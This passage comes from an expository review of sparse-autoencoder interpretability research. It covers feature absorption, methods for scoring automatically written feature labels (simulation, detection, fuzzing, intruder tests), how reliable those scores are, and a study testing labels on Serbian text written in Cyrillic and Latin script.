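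They also trained small autoencoders on artificial data with four known directions. The autoencoders recovered all four when the directions occurred independently, but learned the pattern just described when one direction occurred only with another. A weaker version of the pattern appeared even when the narrower direction occurred without the broader one 5% of the time.

In real models, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature dominates. It misses cases where absorption is spread across several features. It also relies on first letters, which are easy to check but may not be typical of the concepts people care about.

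A broader test by Tian and colleagues supports this. They measured sensitivity with newly written texts and found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew wider in all seven designs they compared. Absorption is one likely cause, though their test doesn't isolate it.

Changing how the autoencoder is trained can reduce absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature for female words in a model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, it was active on "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, it was no longer active on "Lily", which had its own feature. The paper's alternative trains the first features in the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the later ones, so a general feature has to stay active on "Lily" even if a later feature is specific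 to that name. This reduced absorption but made reconstruction slightly worse.

According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the improvement is substantial on a standard set of tests but does not fully resolve the problems. Absorption also affects image dictionaries. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found that it systematically damaged the hierarchies in the dictionaries they tested, whether a general feature switched off completely or only weakened.

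Conversely, several narrow concepts can collapse into one general feature. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and Jiao, 2026) also calls this absorption and works out when it gives a lower loss. Suppose $k$ related concepts are active at once and each has a part of size $\alpha$ that the shared direction cannot express. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active feature, separate features add $\lambda k$ to the loss, while one shared feature adds $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared feature therefore gives a lower loss when $\lambda$ exceeds $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$. So the same sparsity penalty can make a feature narrower or broader than its name, depending on which concepts occur together.

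### Judging features across their whole range

Most features have no stand-in, so Bricken and colleagues also used a human rater. They divided each feature's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them to cover both weak and strong activations.

One of the researchers scored the samples without knowing whether each came from a feature or a neuron. The score, out of 14, covers confidence in the interpretation, how well the active tokens fit it, how specific it is, and how well it fits the output tokens that the feature makes more likely. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, and the median was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, so he could not form any hypothesis for a typical neuron.

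The gap is too large to dismiss, even though the only rater had helped design the scoring. But neurons are a weak comparison, since BERT's neurons were no easier to interpret than random directions. The researchers also left out 460 of the 4,096 features because they were active on fewer than one token in a million or on none.

The scores also differ from specificity in the corpus because each interval counts equally, however many activations it contains. The median is therefore a poor measure of how often a label is right across all activations, but it is more useful for finding where a label stops working. Here too, strong activations fitted the interpretations better than weak ones.

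### Whether the model uses the feature

These checks show when a feature is active, but not whether the model uses it, so Bricken and colleagues also examined how the Arabic feature affects the model's output. The dictionary's training did not use the model's later weights or its output, so it could not directly make the feature's effects match its label.

The first check used the feature's output weights. Multiplying the feature's direction by the model's remaining weights gives a number for every token in the vocabulary, showing roughly how much the feature raises or lowers that token's chance of coming next. Most of these numbers are near zero, but a small, separate group is much higher. The tokens in that group are Arabic characters and the partial tokens that help form them.

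A feature's output weights can mislead if its effect is tiny, or if other features have already ruled out the tokens it promotes. To test the effect on real text, the researchers removed the feature (ablation) and ran the rest of the model. At every token, they replaced the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $\mathbf{x}-f_i\mathbf{d}_i$, where $f_i$ is the feature's activation and $\mathbf{d}_i$ its direction. Predictions of Arabic-script tokens became worse, and the effect was larger where the feature had been more active. The only predictions that improved were for punctuation shared with other scripts.

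They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, where the feature would normally be off, and held the feature at its highest observed value. The model continued with text that matched the feature's label. This shows that the feature can cause Arabic text, but forcing it on puts the model in a state it would rarely reach by itself. Ablation is better evidence of how the model normally uses the feature because it starts from text where the feature is already active.

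In this model, the text that activates a feature and the tokens the feature predicts match unusually well. The model has only one layer, so every feature sits just before the output, and a feature that detects Arabic can be useful simply by predicting more Arabic. The connection is looser in larger models. Liu and Deng (2026) found in *Beyond Activation Patterns* that about a quarter of features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models directly predict output tokens.

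A feature's effects can also differ from what its activating text suggests. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on text about business and finance but promotes the concept of war. The two make sense together, as in "trade war" and "bidding war", but a name based on only one of them would be misleading.

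To measure how common such gaps are, they amplified a feature, collected the text the model then generated, and placed it alongside text from two other amplified features. A second language model had to pick the set that matched the feature's description. For one group of Gemma 2 features, it chose correctly 49% of the time with descriptions based on top-activating examples and 56% with descriptions based on the tokens the feature promotes, compared with 33% for guessing. The descriptions based on top-activating examples were usually better for predicting which text activates the feature.

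### Concepts that no program can recognise

Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked the Arabic, Hebrew, base64 and DNA features because they were easy to analyse. Most features have no simple stand-in, and the paper gives text about fantasy games as an example. The four cases show that dictionaries can contain features that deserve their names, but they don't show how many do.

When Templeton and colleagues moved on to Claude 3 Sonnet, they wanted to test names such as "brain sciences" and "transit infrastructure", which no list of characters can define. They asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to grade how well each activation fitted the proposed name:

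| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The name is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | It is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the active token |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the active token, or related to the text nearby |
| 3 | It clearly describes the active text |

Opus graded about 1,000 activations for each of four features, and the researchers checked some of the grades by hand. All the strong activations fitted the names well, and the fit worsened as activations weakened, as it had for Arabic. Templeton and colleagues suggest that weak activations may reflect low confidence or cover related ideas, that the dictionary may separate concepts imperfectly, or that the name may be slightly wrong.

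This method works for many more concepts than a character count does, but the results are harder to interpret. The 81% figure for Arabic can be compared with a base rate of 0.13%, whereas a grade of 3 has no such baseline and depends on how generously the grader reads a phrase like "brain sciences". The researchers did compare random features with random neurons, and the features were considerably more specific. They chose the four named features for their straightforward meanings, so those four don't represent the whole dictionary.

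The researchers wrote their own test cases for a more abstract feature, which was active on a misspelled variable name in Python. It was also active on similar mistakes in two other programming languages and on division by zero, but not on a misspelled word in English prose. They settled on the name "errors in code" because "typos" would have been too broad and "typos in code" too narrow.

Forcing this feature on made Claude report an error in a correct program. Forcing it to a large negative value made Claude give the output a faulty program would have produced without its bug. Together, these tests support the feature's name better than any number of top examples could, although the researchers suspect that many other features also represent errors in code.

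Sensitivity remained the weak point. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team tried to measure it for the same four features and asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 passages of 128 tokens from 0 to 10 for relevance to each concept. References to the Golden Gate Bridge were too rare to use, but the other three concepts had enough passages rated 9 or 10.

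The named features were inactive on most of these passages, even though one active token in a passage would have counted as a success. The brain sciences feature missed a passage about the growth of nerve fibres in the central nervous system, and the tourist attractions feature missed one about Angkor Wat. Other features were more sensitive, but some matched the concept less well. For example, the most sensitive one for brain sciences seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on people. Anthropic often found further features that covered part of what the named ones had missed, including one that was active close to the word "brain", but could not fully account for every clear instance of a concept.

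## Labels written by a language model from a few top examples

Claude 3 Opus graded names that people had proposed. Proposing names is also slow, and a dictionary can have millions of features to name, so language models now write most labels too. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this method at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, and then to test the labels.

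### How GPT-4 labelled and scored a neuron

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), who tried to improve the labels in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure:

1. **Labelling.** The team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and picked the five with the strongest activations for each neuron. GPT-4 received these excerpts as a list of tokens, each with its activation, and wrote a short description.
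2. **Simulation.** GPT-4 then saw only the description and some new excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token.
3. **Scoring.** The label's score is the correlation between the predicted activations $s_t$ and the real ones $a_t$:

$$r=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)(a_t-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}}$$

Here $\bar s$ and $\bar a$ are the averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The simulator has to match the pattern of the activations but not their overall size.

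A more direct test would replace GPT-2 XL's real activations with the simulated ones and measure how much the model's output changes. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that the team tried this but mostly relied on correlation, which took much less compute and was a reasonable substitute.

The vast majority of OpenAI's labels scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI described most of these neurons as not very interesting. It also warned that even high-scoring labels could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because these labels only describe a correlation.

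The low scores are partly due to the neurons themselves. In layer 10, where the average neuron scored 0.147, the team also searched for directions that would be easier to label, and these averaged 0.718. This is some evidence that directions make better units than neurons, but it is weaker than it looks because the search adjusted the directions to raise this same score.

### Why top examples flatter a label

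The score depends heavily on which excerpts the simulator sees. Random excerpts represent the corpus fairly, but most neurons are so rarely active that a few random excerpts may contain no activations to predict. If a neuron is active on one token in 10,000, five random excerpts of 64 tokens have only a 3% chance of containing any. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which combine strongly activating excerpts with random ones.

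The strongly activating excerpts give the simulator something to predict, but they resemble the ones GPT-4 used to write the label. They also leave out most of the weaker activations, where labels tend to fit worst.

Five random excerpts are too few to reliably expose a label that is too broad. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". Only an excerpt containing "2001" can reveal the mistake. If a share $p$ of excerpts contain it, the chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is $1-(1-p)^5$, or roughly $5p$ when $p$ is small. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, that chance is about 0.5%. The label would therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about one of the two years it names.

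Bills and colleagues found a neuron that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label covering every "stop" scored highly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) argues that the problem of overly broad labels scoring well gets worse with larger dictionaries, because their features are rarer and more specific.

### An audit of the best labels

To find out how accurate the best labels were, Huang and colleagues took a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 with scores of at least 0.8. For each label, they built two sets of sentences:

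- **Sentences that mention the concept.** GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one in a sentence. If the label is right, the neuron should be active on all of them.
- **Sentences that activate the neuron.** The researchers searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active, then asked GPT-3.5 whether the active words fit the label. If the label is right, they all should.

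They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the rest. For labels about spelling, which GPT-3.5 handles badly, they used a program instead.

On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the mentions of the concept, and only 50% of the activating text fitted the label. These are the sensitivity and specificity, in the terms used for the Arabic feature. Huang and colleagues call them precision and recall, respectively, because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity. The neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

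GPT-4's labels contained some information about their neurons. They averaged 0.56 on a measure that combines the two error rates, while labels paired with random neurons scored zero. But labels with higher simulation scores were not more accurate on this measure (the correlation was −0.1). All 300 labels had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, so a relationship would be hard to detect.

The audit counted any activation above zero, whereas GPT-4 wrote its labels from the strongest ones. A higher threshold would probably remove some of the errors, but they still count against these labels because the labels were not explicitly limited to strong activations.

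Some errors also depend on how one reads the label. Over 30% of labels contain the phrase "related to", and others have the form "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It is unclear whether that label predicts activity on question marks.

### Whether the labels find neurons that matter

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. If a neuron represents the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. They ran these swaps on groups of neurons for numbers, verbs, locations and expressions of time, using tasks such as unit conversion and naming capitals.

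They chose the neurons in three ways: by the score of a label that mentioned the concept, at random, or by how closely the neuron's activation followed the relevant words in the test sentences. On most tasks, choosing by label worked no better than choosing at random. The exception was numbers, where choosing by label worked better than choosing at random but still far worse than choosing by activation.

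So the layers contained neurons that strongly influenced the answers, but GPT-4's labels mostly failed to identify them. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. That 20% still includes hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task where changing a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way.

### Detection and fuzzing

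Simulation needs a number for every token, which makes it slow and expensive. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced it with simpler questions, mainly for SAE features:

- In **detection**, a language model reads the label and a few short passages, and says which of them activate the feature.
- In **fuzzing**, each passage has some tokens marked, and the model says whether the marked tokens are the right ones.

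Fuzzing and detection each cost less than $700 per 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, compared with about $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. Because of this saving, Paulo and colleagues could test each label on 100 passages that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that don't. For one large Gemma 2 dictionary, median accuracy was 76% for fuzzing and 74% for detection, compared with 51% for labels assigned at random.

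People rated how well 81 of the labels fitted some of their passages. These ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation, and their scores matched people's ratings about as well.

The same label can score very differently on detection and fuzzing. One feature's label, which began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. When "is needed" is marked in a passage, the marked words easily fit the label. Without the marks, the label is almost useless because most passages contain a linking verb. Running both tests shows whether a label describes the active tokens, the kind of passage they occur in, or both.

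### Random passages and near misses

A label can be too broad or too narrow. A 2024 post by EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Which mistake a test detects depends on the passages it includes where the feature is inactive.

Suppose "stop" occurs 1,000 times in a corpus: 60 times after "don't", 40 times after "won't" and 900 times elsewhere. The feature is active on the 100 occurrences that follow "don't" or "won't". The table shows how three labels would score if a reader applied them without error to equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages.

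| Label | Activations that fit the label | Matching text that activates the feature | Accuracy with random negatives | Accuracy with near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 100% | 10% | 100% | 50% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 60% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The random negatives are ordinary passages, which almost never contain "stop", so the broad label gets a perfect score and beats the narrow one. The near misses all contain "stop" after some other word, so the broad label misclassifies them all, and its accuracy falls to the level of guessing, below that of the narrow label. The label "stop" has high recall (it covers all the activations) but low precision (the feature is inactive on most of the text the label describes).

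Most published scores use random passages as negatives, a weakness that Paulo and colleagues acknowledge. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so a random passage is unlikely to contain the relevant word. The test therefore cannot show whether the feature responds to that word everywhere or only in certain contexts.

Fuzzing has a similar problem. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* score, for instance, uses passages with random tokens highlighted as negatives. One label for web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. To do well on fuzzing, a model only had to recognise a web address, whereas simulation required it to predict which parts of the address would activate the feature. The scoring model may also handle the negatives badly. In early tests, EleutherAI inspected individual features and found that the model failed to recognise wrongly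 marked passages.

Better near misses come from a neighbouring feature, one whose decoder direction is similar. Passages that activate the neighbour but not the feature are likely to be on a related subject. EleutherAI tried this but did not fully account for features that are often active together, so it left the results out of its main findings.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* avoids choosing negatives by replacing the English label with patterns that a program can search for. The program cuts each activating passage it is given down to the shortest ending that still activates the feature, then checks which tokens in that ending can be replaced without switching the feature off. The resulting patterns can be matched against any amount of text, so finding false positives takes little compute. For one feature, 97% of the matches activated it and the patterns covered 56% of its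 activations. For another, both figures were about 5%. These patterns capture only very simple features, so a poor result may mean that the feature is too complex for them.

### Showing the labeller more than the top examples

Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from the strongest activations with labels written from the whole range of activations. The labels from top examples were better for ruling out passages that don't activate the feature, but they failed to cover many of the weaker activations. Labels from the whole range scored higher overall. A test that used only top examples would not have shown this difference.

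For one feature, the label written from the top examples was about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. It scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. The label written from examples across the whole range also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and it scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection. Apparently the feature responds to the spelling "buff", and the top examples made it look like a feature for a concept.

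A wider sample can also make a label worse. For another feature, the top examples produced a clear label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both tests. Given examples from the whole range, the labelling model wrote a vague sentence about prepositions, articles and possession, which scored little better than chance. It may be best to write labels from both kinds of sample and keep whichever scores better on passages from the whole range.

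Neither sample helps much if the feature is easier to describe by its effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature with a detection score of only 0.6 that makes the model produce words about reputation. It activates where such a word might come next, which is hard to see from the activating passages alone.

### Intruder tests

A low score can mean that the feature has no clear pattern or that the labelling model missed it. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) separates the two by testing the feature without a label. An evaluator sees four passages that activate the feature and one "intruder" that doesn't, and has to pick the intruder. Random guessing is right 20% of the time.

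The two researchers took the test themselves for 105 features from dictionaries for SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. They were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% for the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features correlated with theirs at 0.83 and were usually a little lower.

These results suggest that most of the features have a pattern a person can recognise, even among the weaker activations. The researchers saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages for most features, so the score for any single feature is rough.

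In a variation, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different part of the activation range. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, a model could only guess which passage was the odd one out, and would be right 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among four of the strongest ones 51% of the time. When it had to find a strong example among weak ones, its accuracy fell to about 13%, possibly because weak examples are so varied that the strong one looks the most typical.

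An intruder test cannot confirm a feature's name, because the test doesn't use the name. Like any reading of activating examples, it also cannot measure sensitivity. The intruders are passages that activate other features, and they may be about an unrelated subject. A passage about tax law would stand out among four passages containing "don't stop" whether the feature tracked the whole phrase or just the word "stop".

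### How much the score depends on the procedure

Anyone who labels and scores a feature has to choose a corpus, draw examples from it and pick a model to write the label. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, July 2026) measured how much these choices matter. The researchers varied the choices one at a time for dictionaries of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and also tried rewording the finished labels. Each comparison covered 100 to 267 features.

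Their main measure, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance is between features, and the second is between repeated scores for the same feature. A value of 1 means each feature gets the same score every time, and researchers usually consider anything below 0.5 poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. Each cell lists the result for Pythia first and Apertus second.

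| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| The random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| The model that wrote the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| The wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Rewording a label made little difference to its simulation and detection scores, but drawing different examples from the same corpus changed them greatly. On both models, the ten features with the best simulation or detection scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten from another draw little more than expected by chance, and sometimes less.

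On Pythia, the scores of individual features moved up and down across the four corpora, but the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. A dictionary's average score can therefore be fairly steady even when the scores of its individual features are not.

Van der Ben and colleagues compared three dictionary designs and found that the procedure accounted for more of the variation than the design did, on every score and for both models. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%. If two papers use different corpora, a difference in their scores is weak evidence about which dictionary is better.

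Some of the instability across corpora may reflect real differences between them, since a feature can have a clear meaning in computer code and none in an encyclopedia. But scores also changed between the Pile and C4, another broad collection, drawn from the web. The samples were also small. Each corpus supplied 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens, so a feature active on one token in 100,000 would have only about three activations. The intraclass correlation also falls when the features are all about equally easy to label, because there are then few stable differences to detect. Larger samples might give steadier scores, but the study's results are a reason to check this by repeating the draw.

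The layout of the labelling prompt can affect how well the labels score. Lee and colleagues replaced the long list of tokens and activations with plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. The average simulation score rose from 0.17 to 0.21 when GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, but stayed at 0.17 when GPT-4 wrote them.

### Bad labels and bad features

In November 2026, Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *DECODE*, presented a system for working out why a label fails. They applied it to all 16,384 features of a Gemma 2 9B dictionary. Three language models each labelled every feature, and each label received a fuzzing score, a detection score and a score for how similar its meaning was to the activating text. Experts then sorted features into five categories:

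| Category | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Well explained | Nothing: the labels match the pattern in the examples |
| Missed syntax | The labels leave out a shared surface pattern, such as part of a word |
| Missed context | The labels leave out a shared topic, field or tone |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept with no clear boundary |

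A better prompt might fix missed syntax and missed context, which are labelling failures, but no label can repair noisy activation or incoherent splitting, which are faults in the dictionary. The experts saw 20 examples from across each feature's activation range and looked for the pattern themselves before they read the labels. They sorted a small share of the features by hand, and a classifier trained on their decisions sorted most of the others, so a feature's category is usually the classifier's prediction.

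The system treats agreement between the three labelling models as a sign that a label is reliable. This should catch mistakes that only one model makes, but all three could easily give the label "stop" to the "don't stop" feature. The scores would not expose the mistake either, because the non-activating passages are chosen at random.

A more direct test is to write new text that fits the label and check whether it activates the feature. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAEExplainer*, using a language model to write text from published labels. With Neuronpedia's default labels, the success rate was 21% for one layer of Gemma 2 9B and 34% for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

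One default label was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". The language model responded with a sentence about HTML buttons, which didn't activate the feature at all. A text about Dart, a programming language from Google, activated it more strongly than any example in its published record. The default label named a whole field, which was much broader than what the feature represented.

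Tian and colleagues also tested features on newly written text, but they had a model imitate activating examples, so a failure indicated a problem with the feature. Here either the feature or the label could cause a failure. Poor labels caused many of the failures, since labels from stronger models did far better on the same kind of test. For that layer of Gemma 2 9B, the success rate rose from 21% to 40% with labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to 39% with labels by GPT-5.

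He and colleagues raised it further, to 46%, by training a model to write labels. The model proposed several labels for each feature, another model wrote text from each label, and the researchers measured how strongly the text activated the feature. They then trained the labelling model to prefer labels whose text activated the feature more strongly.

This training could favour labels that are too narrow. A label's reward depends only on the strongest activation among its texts, so naming one reliable trigger is enough, even if the label leaves out most of what the feature responds to. The label for the Dart feature, for example, names a particular library and file. But the new labels are not simply narrower, since they scored 77% on a separate test of how well labels describe the text that activates a feature, compared with 63% for the default labels. Labels by GPT-5 also scored 77%, without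 this training.

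## Labels tested on Serbian in two alphabets

A label can do well on English text and still fail when the same ideas appear in another language. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one alphabet into the other without losing anything. The word for "book", for example, is *књига* in Cyrillic and *knjiga* in Latin.

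The four corpora in the BERT study differed in topic, style and much else. A Serbian sentence has the same wording and meaning in either alphabet, so if a feature responds to only one version, the cause must be the characters or how the model splits them into tokens. Both alphabets are also in ordinary use for Serbian. Russian would be less suitable because few people write it in Latin letters, and a feature might fail on such text just because it is unusual.

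### Twelve versions of each sentence

Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, with about 100 each from news, educational texts for children and travel guides. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin, which a program converted from the Cyrillic. Each version comes with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, which makes 3,600 texts in total.

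Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them. Native speakers accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian without changes, and corrected the rest.

Karne ran the texts through Gemma 3 27B and used Google's public dictionaries, with 16,384 features per layer, to record which features were active on the last token of each text. The Jaccard index measures how similar two sets of active features, $A$ and $B$, are:

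$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The index is the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one. It runs from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical sets). At layer 31, a text had about 22 active features on average. If two texts have 22 each and share 12, together they have 32 different features, and the index is 12/32, or about 0.38. The last column of the table converts each average in this way.

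| Texts compared | What differs | Mean Jaccard index | Shared features out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | Alphabet | 0.73 | 19 |
| English and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 | 17 |
| Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | Language | 0.50 | 15 |
| English and Russian paraphrase | Alphabet, language and wording | 0.39 | 12 |
| English and unrelated Russian sentence | All of these and meaning | 0.13 | 5 |

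An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share only their meaning, yet their feature overlap is three times that of unrelated sentences, peaking at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. The pattern was broadly the same in two smaller Gemma models and in Llama 3.1 8B, although the overlaps in Llama were lower. This is good evidence that many features respond to meaning and not only to particular words or letters.

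But the result applies to the ends of sentences. When Karne averaged over all the tokens, the results were erratic across layers, and when he took each feature's maximum, nearly all the overlaps were close to 1.

### How often features miss the Serbian version

To test the labels, Karne first looked for features that seemed to track the meaning of a particular sentence. He kept a feature–sentence pair only if the feature was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. He then took the feature's label from Neuronpedia, which had labels for four layers, and used a language model to discard labels about spelling, formatting or a particular language. This left labels that describe content, such as "musical instruments".

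If such a label is right, the feature should also be active on other versions of the sentence. The miss rate is the share of pairs in which it isn't:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic misses ÷ Latin misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
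| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

The gap was largest at layer 53, where the features missed an average of 30.1% of the Serbian sentences, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. At layer 16, the Serbian rate was only 1.4 times the English rate. The ratio grew between the two layers partly because the English rate halved.

The worst figure in the table is from layer 53, where the features were active on 65% of the Serbian Cyrillic sentences, compared with about 4% of unrelated sentences in the same alphabet. So a feature that responded in English and Russian usually responded in Serbian too.

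In one striking miss, a feature labeled "mice" was active on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about diabetic mice but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version, which a reader could not have predicted from the label.

### Why the gap with English is an upper bound

Karne chose the pairs by their activity on English and Russian, without using any Serbian sentences, which gives English and Russian an advantage. The English paraphrase rewords a sentence that had already activated the feature, and so does the Russian original.

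An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a feature responds to 80% of the relevant sentences in every language, and its responses in different languages are independent. Suppose also that when it responds to an English sentence, it responds to the paraphrase 95% of the time. If we test only sentences whose English original activates the feature, it will miss 5% of the English paraphrases and 20% of the Serbian versions, even though it is equally reliable in both languages.

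Responses to real translations are surely related, so the effect is probably weaker than this. But the study doesn't show how much of the gap it explains, so Karne treats the cross-language differences as upper bounds. One way to find out would be to choose pairs by their activity on Serbian and then test them on English.

The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets avoids this problem because Karne did not use either alphabet to choose the pairs. At layer 53, the ratio was 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). It was almost the same with labels from a different language model, and it reached 1.33 in Gemma 3 12B. At layer 16, there was no clear difference between the alphabets.

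Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text the model has seen most. English makes up roughly 40% to 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, Russian 6% to 7%, and Serbian less than 0.3%. A 2016 estimate put Serbian usage at about 70% Latin and 30% Cyrillic. The miss rates rise as these shares fall, but four kinds of text are too few to rule out other explanations.

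Tokenization is one of them. Gemma uses about 2.3 tokens per word for Serbian Cyrillic and 2.0 for Serbian Latin. Karne found that this difference explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the alphabets. But the calculation averaged the overlap across all layers, so it is weak evidence about the misses at layer 53, where the alphabets differ most.

### What the missed sentences contain

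A miss counts against a label only if the sentence contains the concept the label names. Karne checked 60 misses by hand. The label at least partly fitted the feature's top examples in 92% of them, but the missed sentence at least partly contained the concept in only 58%. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands.

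In the other 42% of the misses, the label doesn't explain why the feature was active in English and Russian. It evidently leaves out part of what the feature responds to. These misses therefore show that the label is bad, but they don't show that the feature fails to recognise the named concept in Serbian.

This check doesn't give a corrected miss rate, because Karne did not examine the sentences the features caught. If 42% of those also lacked the concept, the miss rate for sentences that contain it would be unchanged. Karne was the only judge, and he could see which alphabet each feature had missed.

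The measurement could overstate the misses in two ways. A feature that is active on the Serbian word for "mice" but inactive by the end of the sentence would count as a miss. A weaker response can also look like no response, because these dictionaries set a feature to zero below a threshold. At layer 31 the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, so a response 40% weaker would switch off half of the active features. Karne also suggests that a more general feature may be active instead in Serbian, but he did not test this.

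### New text in the same language

Features can miss relevant text even when the language doesn't change. Tian and colleagues measure this by having a model write new texts from examples, without a label. In early trials, adding an automatic label to the examples made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because such labels were sometimes too general.

Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for Gemma 2 2B dictionaries with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The average feature in the larger dictionaries therefore missed about one new text in seven. This is within the range Karne found for English paraphrases, although the models and methods differ.

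The test is fairly easy, since the new texts imitate examples that already activate the feature. But they aren't simply copies, as only 3.1% of pairs of a new text and a real example shared a run of five or more tokens, compared with 3.7% of pairs of real examples. Before the test, Tian and colleagues filtered out 51% of features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger, including features that often stopped responding to shortened examples.

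A high automated interpretability score was little guide to sensitivity. The two had a correlation of 0.24.

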